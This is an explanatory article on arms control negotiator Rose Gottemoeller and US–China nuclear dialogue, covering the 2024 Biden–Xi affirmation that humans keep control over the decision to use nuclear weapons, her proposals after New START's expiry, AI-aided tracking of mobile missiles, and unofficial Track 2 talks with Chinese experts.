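# Rose Gottemoeller on US–China Dialogue over AI and Nuclear Weapons

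## Who is Rose Gottemoeller, and what did Biden and Xi affirm in 2024?

Rose Gottemoeller (born 1953) is an American arms control negotiator and scholar. She was the chief US negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the deployed strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. She later became deputy secretary general of NATO and now works at Stanford University. She has argued for nuclear talks between the United States and China. AI became part of the two countries' official nuclear agenda in 2024. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed in a single sentence that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (the "2024 affirmation").

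According to Stanford CISAC's biographical page, *Rose Gottemoeller*, she directed the Carnegie Moscow Center, a think tank, from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 and 2010, as assistant secretary of state for arms control, verification and compliance, she led the American side in the New START negotiations. She then served for nearly five years as under secretary of state for arms control and international security, and was at NATO from 2016 to 2019. She is now at Stanford, as a senior research scholar at the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and a research fellow at the Hoover Institution.

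Most of this work concerned Russia and dealt with numbers and inspections. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and gave each side ways to monitor the other. It did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range battlefield weapons. In *Policy Impact Spotlight*, a profile of her from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Gottemoeller says the next step is a "more direct kind of constraint and oversight of warheads". The 2024 affirmation, by contrast, contains nothing to count or inspect. Neither government has recorded an official role for her in it. She had left office years before, and neither government's account of the Lima meeting mentions her.

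### Some terms

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders receive warning, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, stresses that this includes the president's advisers as well as the hardware. AI can therefore enter the system at many points before a launch order.

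Having a human in the loop means that a person, not a machine, must take a specified step in a decision. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which covers weapons in general, a human operator must select the target and authorise the attack. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it first.

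Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons, though the United States and China define its scope differently. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, while Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve former officials, retired officers and scholars, who can often keep meeting when their governments have stopped. Gottemoeller told the Freeman Spogli Institute that academic Track 2 dialogue could help eventually bring China to official talks.

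### How the human-control rule entered American policy

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that nuclear powers declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he proposed such a pledge inside the government in mid-2021. He said that Defense Department officials found the idea odd, and that it got into the administration's nuclear review partly because they had "bigger fish to fry".

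The result was a sentence in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the administration's main public statement of nuclear policy. It commits the United States "in all cases" to keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence does not mention AI. It appears in a passage on accidental and unauthorised launch, next to assurances about alert levels and safeguards. In the preceding paragraph, the department conceded that the United States had made little progress in strategic dialogue with China.

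Britain and France publicly made similar commitments before the Pentagon released its unclassified review on 27 October 2022, although Vaddi recalls them following the American sentence with their own versions later that year. Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 promised "human political control" of British nuclear weapons whatever use the country made of AI in its strategic systems. On 29 July, in a joint working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged "human control and involvement" for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The three governments had probably coordinated their language beforehand, since the joint paper describes the pledge as long-standing policy.

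All three countries have kept the commitment. The British defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) repeated the British formula in March 2026 in *Nuclear Weapons*, a written parliamentary answer. France cited the joint pledge in its report to the 2026 treaty conference. The Arms Control Association records that the Trump administration restated the American commitment in May 2026, again with the words "informing and executing". Congress adopted a slightly narrower version in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in the execution of a president's nuclear decisions, but left out the stage at which advisers and systems inform those decisions.

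### The approach to China

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to The Washington Times (2024), rumours spread before the meeting that they would announce a ban on AI in various weapons, including nuclear warheads, but they did not. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI outcome "a modest deliverable": the two governments would hold talks on the technology but had not yet settled the format, and the Chinese account of this was vaguer than the American one.

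Washington made its request in public on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control and that "we would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Reuters' Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* that Dean also hoped the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would take up the pledge.

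Twelve days later the AI talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and Yang Tao, who ran the North American department of the Chinese foreign ministry, led the Chinese. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from bodies responsible for foreign affairs, science, economic planning, industry and the internet. It lists no defence ministry for either country, and the White House did not mention nuclear weapons in its summary. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) noted in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that an American official had declined to say before the meeting whether nuclear weapons would be a priority.

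Most of what the two governments publicised was disagreement. The Americans complained of Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", a reference to export controls on advanced chips. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at Singapore's RSIS, pointed out that the officials were mid-level and that neither side had expected a concrete result. He proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a topic for the next round.

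By one account, it had already come up. On 24 June Chhabra told a conference at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that every country should sign up to this. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing had rejected the limit during the Geneva talks. The newspaper was paraphrasing Chhabra rather than quoting him, so it is hard to tell whether the Chinese delegation opposed the principle or simply declined to adopt an American text. At the same conference Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell was a little more hopeful. He said China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its arsenal but might discuss related issues, and he thought both countries had some understanding of the challenge AI posed to nuclear command and control.

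The Biden administration meanwhile tightened US rules. On 24 October 2024, it published a framework for AI in national security that forbids federal agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Liang (2024) explains in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies can't seek a waiver from this prohibition, though they can from some of the framework's other requirements.

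### Lima, 16 November 2024

Three weeks later Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents, which ran for about 90 minutes on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

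The Chinese foreign ministry published two accounts, and the second is closer to the American text than to the first. The first, the main readout, is printed beside the White House's in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. In English, its nuclear clause is identical to the American one except that the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. The readout omits the sentence on military AI and any reference to the risks of AI systems. Its only other language on AI is the phrases about international cooperation and AI for good. A day later the ministry's spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" and includes both the risks and the call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" towards AI in the military domain.

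China seems to have accepted the whole American formula but given it less prominence. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* noted that the nuclear line came at the very end of the main body of the Chinese readout, and suggested that this placement might reflect Beijing's reluctance. That is possible, but the spokesperson's text lists the same line among the meeting's "common understandings", in nearly the American wording, and a government that wanted to back away from the line would probably not have published it twice in two days.

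Neither government released a signed joint document. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the result an agreement. Vaddi, who worked on the issue in the same administration, would not call it that. He told ChinaTalk that in US–China arms control it counts as a win to "get the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting".

Sullivan explained the statement's purpose to reporters that day (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He didn't think anyone was about to hand launch decisions to a machine: "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." His longer-term concern was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He said they had to start somewhere, and human control was a straightforward proposition to start with. He described the Lima statement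 as nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

Sullivan said this was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. Liang, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the leaders had "renewed" their commitment, but Chhabra's remarks in June make an earlier Chinese commitment very unlikely. A reporter asked what had changed, given that China had declined to join a similar text at a military AI summit in Seoul that autumn. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. He replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps". Asked whether the incoming Trump administration would honour it, he said he had no assurances.

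### What the sentence covers

The affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not name AI, which comes in through the surrounding paragraph and Sullivan's explanation. It is also much shorter than the American pledge of 2022, which covered human involvement in "informing and executing" decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The affirmation leaves out the steps before and after the decision, and it does not mention ending nuclear use.

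Early warning is the first of the steps that the Lima formula doesn't mention. A president learns of incoming missiles from sensors and software. AI might detect an attack sooner and give the president more time to think, but it might also mistake something harmless for an attack. If the president then ordered retaliation because of the false alarm, the order would still comply with the Lima formula, because a human would have made the decision.

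Targeting and decision support raise a similar difficulty. Vaddi describes systems that could merge intelligence reports during a war, judge which targets other strikes had already destroyed, and recommend options to the president. He also imagines a more distant case in which a president approves a single option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and hit their targets without further approval. A human would make the first decision, but the formula does not specify how much of what follows must also be decided by humans.

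The Americans who promoted the rule are content with some of these omissions. McGuire says people often misstate the rule as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control. He calls that "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection. He wanted the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. Even the longer American pledge, which requires a person at the critical steps, does not bar software from them.

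The sentence also makes no provision for verification, such as data exchanges, inspections or follow-up meetings, and Vaddi says each military closely guards how it is building AI into its forces. Anyone checking compliance would first need to know what counts as human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute, found broad agreement among states that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions must remain under human oversight.

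## Why does Gottemoeller want nuclear talks with China, and where does AI come in?

Gottemoeller wants nuclear talks with China because the United States now has two large nuclear rivals instead of one, and she thinks it can prepare for both more safely if each accepts some limits. AI plays a small part in her argument. She writes about it mainly as a tool that could help one country find another's hidden missiles. She does not propose an agreement on AI in the works where she argues for talks with China, and no public comment by her on the 2024 affirmation could be found.

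### Two negotiations instead of one

Gottemoeller's essay *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet*, published in Foreign Affairs on 15 April 2025, opens with Donald Trump, who had called nuclear weapons "big monsters" and complained about their cost. She called Trump's interest "fortuitous", since New START had less than a year to run and Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) quotes her proposal that Washington hold "two parallel negotiations", one with Moscow and one with Beijing, and "exercise mutual restraint in order to avoid a nuclear arms race". Brussels Sprouts, a podcast on which she was a guest, summarised her reasoning that Russia and China are drawing closer and that the United States could face coordinated nuclear threats or a three-way arms race.

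In *Lessons From the Cold War on Preventing a U.S.-China Arms Race*, a 2021 Politico article published a week after Biden and Xi held a video summit, Gottemoeller wrote that three-way talks between the United States, Russia and China were neither possible nor "particularly desirable". The United States and Russia had roughly equal arsenals, decades of treaties and a working group already discussing the next one. China had a much smaller arsenal and far less experience of such talks, so she did not expect it to "jump into nuclear reduction negotiations". She thought Russia could help by holding its own stability talks with China.

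Matthew Kroenig and Alyxandra Marine disagree. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, argue that China's rise as a third nuclear superpower has made two-sided agreements "structurally inadequate". (In 2021 Gottemoeller had cited Kroenig as one of the experts who thought negotiation would not work. The article she cited had "the Arms-Control Fantasy" in its title.)

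A three-way treaty would have to set limits for three unequal arsenals. Equal limits would invite China to build up to them, and unequal ones would require China to accept permanent inferiority. Separate talks avoid that problem, but they would still affect each other. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists American worries about China's buildup among the main obstacles to extending New START with Russia. Washington will find it hard to accept a limit in one negotiation without some idea of what the other will produce.

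### What she would ask for

Gottemoeller set out her goals for each country in her *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an "Arms Race 2.0"* on 10 December 2025. Her first priority was to finish modernising American missiles, submarines and bombers on schedule, and her second was to prepare to load more warheads onto existing missiles in case China built up quickly. Talks would run alongside this work, and she told the senators that diplomacy "should never be conducted for its own sake".

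The Pentagon has estimated that China may have 1,500 warheads in 2035. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700. If China deployed all 1,500, it would have none in reserve, while the United States could still add more from its stockpile. Gottemoeller therefore concluded that Washington should plan now but did not need to add warheads immediately. She wanted to avoid a rapid Russian buildup during the same years.

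She therefore wanted to keep the existing limits with Russia. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired. Gottemoeller urged Trump to accept, and to ask Russia to resume inspections, notifications and data exchanges for the treaty's last weeks.

With China she wanted to start a conversation between the two presidents about predictability and transparency, which she said had "never taken place before". She suggested four concrete results:

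- China would agree not to undermine the limits in New START.
- It would accept a ban on fractional orbital bombardment systems, which put a warhead briefly into orbit and bring it down before it has circled the Earth.
- It would recommit to the existing ban on placing nuclear weapons in space.
- The two countries would set up a nuclear risk reduction centre, like the one linking Washington and Moscow, for routine communication. She cited her April essay for this idea.

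The last of these is risk reduction rather than arms control. The first would have constrained Beijing little for some time, at least if it meant staying below the treaty's ceilings. Even with all 1,500 projected warheads deployed, China would be just under the limit of 1,550. The orbital ban would restrict it more, since China reportedly tested such a system in 2021.

It is less clear what China would get in return. Gottemoeller mentioned money saved for trade and economic priorities, and worldwide approval for both presidents. But in 2021 she warned American negotiators to expect China to complain about missile defences and about accurate conventional missiles that could destroy Chinese nuclear targets. She offered nothing on either in her testimony, and this is the largest gap in her package. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* says that Trump will have to discuss subjects "that will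 not be comfortable for Washington" if he wants results, which seems right.

The plan's call for China to promise not to undermine the New START limits would now mean little, because those limits no longer bind anyone. Trump called Putin's offer "a good idea", but according to CISAC, Washington ignored it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The administration wanted a broader agreement that would include China and cover all Russian warheads, which Trump had sought without success in his first term. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks on a replacement had still not begun.

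### How AI could expose hidden missiles

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It discourages a first strike because the attacker expects to be hit back. The United States relies mainly on submarines for this capability, while Russia and China rely more on missiles on vehicles that keep moving and can hide in forests or other cover.

Gottemoeller discusses AI most fully in relation to these missiles. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an article for the Texas National Security Review, she explains how they could become impossible to hide. Commercial satellites already pass over the same place several times a day, and their sensors can capture images in darkness and through cloud. They produce far more images than analysts can examine. AI tools can sort the images and detect changes on the ground, which narrows down where a launcher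 might be. If commanders receive that information fast enough, they can aim at the launcher before it moves. She wrote that the imaging technology and analytic tools already existed, but that such real-time information would not be available immediately.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, 50 launchers survive. If better tracking raises that chance to 95%, only 5 survive, and the country would need 1,000 launchers to still have 50 left. Improvements in the attacker's software and sensors could therefore push the defender towards a much larger arsenal.

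The same calculation shows why a completely disarming strike is difficult. If the attacker's successes and failures are independent of each other, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is *p* raised to the power of 100. At a *p* of 0.95, that is about 0.6 per cent. The attacker would need a *p* of roughly 0.993 to have an even chance. *p* covers both finding a launcher and destroying it, so if the two steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 97.5 per cent of the time to reach 0.95 overall. AI helps mostly with finding the launchers. If the launchers shared a weakness, such as a camouflage method that the software learned to see through, many could be lost together, which would make the results less predictable.

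Gottemoeller shares much of this doubt. She thinks an attacker would find it "extraordinarily difficult" to aim at many moving launchers at once, and notes that some people believe it can't be done. Defenders can also use new technology for decoys and concealment, and she calls a perfectly timed strike from many scattered platforms "far-fetched". But she worries that governments will prepare for such a strike anyway, as the United States has for almost 70 years without knowing how real the danger was. If leaders believe their hidden missiles can be found, they have a reason to keep all of them on high alert and to fire before they lose them, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

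Gottemoeller credits earlier writers, including Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, with the argument that nuclear forces were becoming harder to hide. Her own contribution is to predict that the United States, Russia and China will lose their secure retaliatory forces at about the same time, "20 or 25 years hence", because none of them will let the others get far ahead. She suggests that equal vulnerability might even be stabilising, but admits that "risky asymmetries" could emerge before then. Her case that submarines will become vulnerable is weaker. She had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, and began to question that view only when quantum sensing arrived.

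The estimate is five years old, and AI has advanced quickly since then. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that even if AI never undermines deterrence, it could cause trouble by encouraging arms races and riskier postures and by giving leaders less time to respond. On that view, the problem could arise before the 2040s.

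### What there would be to negotiate

Gottemoeller proposes three routes for negotiators. In the first, nuclear powers would declare each other's retaliatory forces off limits as targets. The second would make those forces more predictable through information exchanges and secure communication between leaders. The third would limit the technologies and weapons themselves. She says the history of technology control is "not encouraging" but thinks it deserves another look.

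Verification would be difficult because a promise not to target something leaves nothing to inspect, and much of the new danger lies in software, whereas older treaties dealt with hardware that inspectors could count. Gottemoeller's partial answer is that satellites and data analysis can also help monitor an agreement. But a satellite that confirms how many launchers a country has may also help an enemy find them. New START obliged the United States and Russia not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. She warned the Senate that this obligation would lapse with the treaty, for the first time in over fifty years.

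Gottemoeller was more sceptical about limits on technology in her Politico article from the same autumn. She advised the United States and China to "avoid trying to limit new technologies" because both would probably evade the restrictions. Her example was the first strategic arms agreement of the 1970s, which froze the number of intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union responded by putting several warheads on each missile, and the Americans soon deployed similar weapons on their submarines. She preferred that Washington and Beijing share information about new technology and clear up misperceptions. She did not mention AI, but she suggested discussing the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, which is about as close as she came to the subject of the 2024 affirmation.

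She did not take up the affirmation later either, though she had obvious occasions to do so. In her Senate testimony, about a year after Lima, she discussed at length what Trump should ask of Xi but mentioned neither AI nor the human-control sentence. She has given at least two interviews since New START expired. The published notes for *After New START* (Gottemoeller and Panda, 2026) describe a discussion of her negotiations with Russia and of China's new role. The Lowy Institute's *The nuclear arms race nobody is talking about* (2026) summarizes a June interview on the three-way nuclear stand-off and the lessons of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Neither summary mentions the affirmation. It would be a mistake to count her as a supporter or a critic of it.

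### Can Washington race in AI and restrain it too?

In *The Case Against a New Arms Race* (2022), Gottemoeller advised the United States to focus on new military technology rather than more warheads. She argued that nuclear weapons had little room left for improvement, since "one can split the atom in only so many ways", and that the important innovations were in sensing, data analysis and drone swarms (large groups of small automated weapons that attack together). She wanted nuclear modernisation to continue as planned, with the "main emphasis" elsewhere. She also feared that China would "outrun U.S. artificial intelligence innovation" and open a dangerous gap in military capabilities.

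This is hard to square with any broad restraint on military AI, and she did not call for one. It fits better with a narrow rule like the Lima sentence, which leaves both countries free to use AI for sensors, drones and intelligence as long as a human decides on nuclear use. (That is an inference from her position. She has not made the connection herself.)

Her goal of slowing China's nuclear buildup is in deeper tension with her wish for the United States to stay ahead in sensors and AI tools, because these technologies could expose Chinese mobile missiles. A Chinese planner who reads her two articles together might well conclude, as in the calculation above, that China needs more missiles. She would probably reply that falling behind is worse, since American forces would then be vulnerable while others' were not. But that argument applies equally to China. It also makes the information-sharing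 she proposes more urgent but less likely, because neither side will want to explain how well it can track the other.

### The charge of wishful thinking

David Trachtenberg, a former deputy under secretary of defence and now vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, criticised the case for arms control in June 2025, two months after Gottemoeller's essay appeared. He quotes her proposal under the heading "The Dangers of Wishful Thinking". He argues that arms control requires a shared wish for stability. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia are building up their nuclear forces to help overturn it, so treaties would treat only a symptom of the conflict. He borrows the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that only friendly countries can agree on arms control, and they don't need it. He also fears that hope of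 a deal will delay American modernisation.

Gottemoeller does not seem to have answered him by name, but her testimony in December deals with several of his points. She put modernisation first. She accepted that Russia had cheated on its treaties, and said American intelligence had caught it testing a forbidden missile. She pointed to the record of the United States and Russia, which each went from 12,000 deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 in thirty years, though she added that both had also made cuts on their own.

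Her best evidence against Gray's paradox is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *How to Stop a New Nuclear Arms Race*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay that Majalla republished, she recalls that American and Soviet diplomats wrote the treaty together while their governments were on opposite sides in Vietnam and the Middle East. The two governments needed an agreement and reached one even though they were enemies. Rivals can disagree about the world order and still both want to avoid blundering into a nuclear war.

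Trachtenberg's claim that Moscow had "no interest" in mutual restraint also looks weaker than it did. He quoted the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov, who found it "very difficult to imagine the beginning of such negotiations". Three months later Putin made his offer on New START, and by September 2026 Peskov was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday". Such statements are easy to make, and Putin's offer did not include verification, but Washington never tested whether he meant it.

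Gottemoeller and Trachtenberg are closer on China than the title of his article suggests. He favours regular communication with both rivals but objects to turning it into a negotiation from which Washington expects concrete results. Much of what Gottemoeller wants from Beijing at first is communication. They disagree about the orbital ban and about whether talking is likely to help. Trachtenberg thinks it will probably expose more disagreement.

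### Beijing's refusal and the talks of November 2023

China usually says its arsenal is too small for it to join nuclear negotiations. In June 2023, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson at the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China's nuclear strength was "far from being on par" with that of the United States and Russia and that the time was "not ready yet" (Kimball, 2023). The American and Russian arsenals were each about nine times larger than China's at the time.

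Gottemoeller largely accepts this as an objection to cuts. She proposes starting with subjects where the difference in warheads matters less. In 2021 she suggested space, and in her 2022 essay she added intermediate-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons, where she thought the two countries had "relatively equal capabilities". This is doubtful for the missiles, because a treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having ground-launched ones until 2019, while China faced no such limit.

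The size of China's arsenal also doesn't explain why China has turned down talks that would not limit it. The Heritage Foundation's *Arms Control After New START* criticizes Beijing for consistently rejecting even non-binding steps, such as confidence-building measures and basic discussions of strategic stability. The criticism is mostly fair for recent years, but "consistently" is an overstatement, because the Obama administration held several rounds of stability talks with China.

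The best test is the single round of official arms control talks that the two governments held in Washington in November 2023. A senior American official set out the agenda beforehand in *China US to Meet* (2023), a news report reposted by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. The United States would raise channels for crisis communication and ask about China's nuclear expansion, its doctrine and its understanding of strategic stability. Mutual restraint might come "further down the road". Gottemoeller had recommended a similar start to such talks, with patience and no early demand for cuts. Liang and Kuramitsu reported the following year that China had never given a substantive answer to the American proposals. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

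That result counts against her plan, because the risk reduction centre she proposed in 2025 resembles the crisis channels that China had already ignored. The suspension also broke a rule she considers essential. She wants nuclear talks kept apart from other conflicts, according to the Siren Network's podcast summary *Nuclear Negotiator Rose Gottemoeller on NATO, Russia & China*. Beijing had now tied them to Taiwan, as Moscow had earlier tied them to Ukraine.

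Gottemoeller gave the Senate three reasons to expect a better answer in 2026. Xi had agreed to meet Trump, a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 had for the first time shown some willingness to explore "transparency" about nuclear weapons, and Chinese participants in unofficial meetings had begun to explain why their country was modernising its arsenal. The first reason shows only that Xi was willing to meet. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the Arms Control Association found that the white paper blamed the United States for threats to strategic stability and neither acknowledged China's buildup nor explained the thinking behind it. Gottemoeller conceded that the meaning of the new language was not yet clear.

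That leaves the involvement of the leaders themselves. Gottemoeller had also placed her hopes there in 2021, when she wrote that Biden and Xi had "taken ownership" of the stability dialogue, and it took two more years to produce one round of talks. Yet in November 2024, four months after suspending those talks, Xi accepted the sentence on human control, which didn't require China to change its arsenal or disclose anything about it.

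## What part has she played in unofficial talks with Chinese experts?

Gottemoeller took part in at least two rounds of an unofficial dialogue on nuclear weapons with Chinese experts, in April and December 2025. The December round covered AI. The public evidence of her role is two short notices from a Hong Kong foundation that backed the dialogue, which list her as a participant but don't quote her.

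### Jiaxing and Beijing

The US–China Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue is a Track 2 exchange. It held its second round on 24 and 25 April 2025 in Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, nine days after Foreign Affairs published Gottemoeller's call for talks with Beijing. The foundation's notice, CUSEF's *The 2nd China-U.S. Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue Held* (2025), lists five topics:

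- relations between the two countries in Trump's second term
- their nuclear strategies and policies
- the nuclear situation worldwide
- crises and conflicts that might arise between them
- how to prevent and manage such crises

AI is not on the list, though someone could have raised it under several of these headings.

The other Americans named with Gottemoeller are Stephen Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and James Ellis, a retired admiral who led Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. The Chinese experts included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Zhang Tuosheng and Zhu Junwei of the Grandview Institution, a think tank in Beijing.

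The same four Americans attended the third round in Beijing on 16 and 17 December, less than a week after Gottemoeller testified to the Senate. According to CUSEF (2025), it covered nuclear deterrence, crisis prevention, risk management, and the effect of AI and other emerging technologies on nuclear security. None of the Chinese participants named had been listed in the April notice. They were Jia Qingguo of Peking University, Shen Dingli of Grandview, the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo, and Sun Xiangli of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Sun still worked for the academy, while all four Americans had left government.

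The participants "generally agreed" that the two countries should keep talking about strategic stability and look into talks among the five recognised nuclear powers. They saw opportunities to cooperate in 2026 on peaceful nuclear energy, non-proliferation and nuclear terrorism. AI is not on that list, so the discussion of it may not have produced anything the organisers wanted to announce.

The notices are good evidence that Gottemoeller attended. They don't show which panels she joined, whether she spoke about AI, or whether she accepted the group's conclusions. Crediting her with the interest in five-power talks would be especially risky, since she argued in 2021 against bringing even three countries into one negotiation.

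The Jiaxing round may have informed her testimony to senators that Chinese participants in unofficial meetings had begun to explain their country's buildup. Chinese experts gave one such explanation in July 2025 at a different dialogue, organised by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that they said the current perception was that China's arsenal was too small even for minimum deterrence, meaning just enough weapons to deter a first strike. The paper does not mention Gottemoeller.

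Neither notice gives a date or a participant list for the first round, and no announcement of a 2026 round has been found. Two other exchanges are easy to confuse with this one. The National Committee on US–China Relations held a "strategic security dialogue" in Guizhou in October 2025, which it says covered Taiwan, the South China Sea and cybersecurity. In November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, met Grandview and others in Beijing to discuss fail-safe reviews, in which a country checks its own nuclear weapon systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The participants also compared views on the risks AI might add. NTI's list of its delegation includes Paul Dean, the former State Department official who had asked China for a human-control pledge, but not Gottemoeller.

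### The organisers and their ties to Beijing

The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) described itself as a co-organiser in April and as a supporter in December, when it named Grandview and the British group Inter Mediate as the organisers. CUSEF's president, James Chau, moderated panels at both rounds. The foundation did not specify in its notices what support it gave, so it isn't clear whether it paid for the Americans' travel.

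Inter Mediate works on peace negotiations. According to its *About us* page, Jonathan Powell, who led British negotiations on Northern Ireland, founded it in 2011. His current post as Britain's national security adviser has drawn attention to the group's Chinese partner, Grandview. A news report, *UK's Jonathan Powell co-hosted events with think-tank linked to Chinese intelligence*, cites Western analysts who connect some of Grandview's experts to China's intelligence agencies. Grandview is privately incorporated and calls itself independent.

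The foundation has faced criticism for longer. Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first chief executive after the handover to China, established it in 2008 and chaired it until October 2023, when he became chairman emeritus (CUSEF, *China-United States Exchange Foundation Announces Leadership Progression*, 2023). For most of that time he was also a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. In a letter to Columbia University, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called the conference a key forum of the united front, the party's effort to win influence outside its own ranks. The committee alleged that conference officials guide the foundation, and noted that several firms representing the foundation had registered under the US law on foreign agents. The University of Texas at Austin refused the foundation's money over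 such concerns (Lam and Chung, *University of Texas at Austin rejects funding from Hong Kong-based foundation*).

The foundation replies that it is independent and non-governmental. *The China-U.S. Exchange Foundation and United Front Lobbying Laundering in American Politics*, a critical account from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes a 2018 letter in which the exchange foundation's executive director wrote that private donations support its work. That may well be true, but it only partly answers the critics, because a privately funded foundation can still take political guidance. Tung's two posts are the best evidence of a tie. The registrations are weaker evidence, since they show only that American firms disclosed work for a foreign client.

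The meetings can still be useful despite these ties, because Americans who want to understand Chinese nuclear policy need to meet people with some connection to the Chinese state. Jia Qingguo, who attended in December, sits on the standing committee of the same advisory conference. But the foundation has an interest in presenting dialogue with Beijing as productive, so its summaries of what the participants agreed on deserve some caution. There seems to be no public American account of the two rounds to compare them with.

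### What Track 2 is supposed to do

Four months before attending the Jiaxing round, Zhu Junwei gave three reasons in *Talk, Talk, Talk* (Zhu, 2024) why Beijing was avoiding official talks on strategic stability. First, the two governments disagree about what the term covers. In 2017 Chinese officers proposed a dialogue that would include politics, economics and technology, but the Americans wanted a narrower one. Second, they disagree about transparency, which China considers unfair while its arsenal is so much smaller. Third, China lacks experience. Zhu writes that recent military reforms and personnel changes have put the subject in the hands of officials who do not know its basic concepts well.

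Unofficial talks could help with the first and third of these. Experts can work out a definition that both governments might accept, and Chinese participants can learn the subject before they have to negotiate. The dispute over transparency is harder for them to settle, because it concerns what China is willing to reveal. (Zhu also writes that China has never taken part in an official dialogue on strategic stability. That is difficult to square with the rounds held under Obama, unless Zhu is using a strict definition.)

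After the July 2025 dialogue, the American delegation met staff at the US embassy in Beijing. Once home, the delegation briefed two State Department offices, one for strategic stability and one for China policy. Peach does not report what the officials did with the information.

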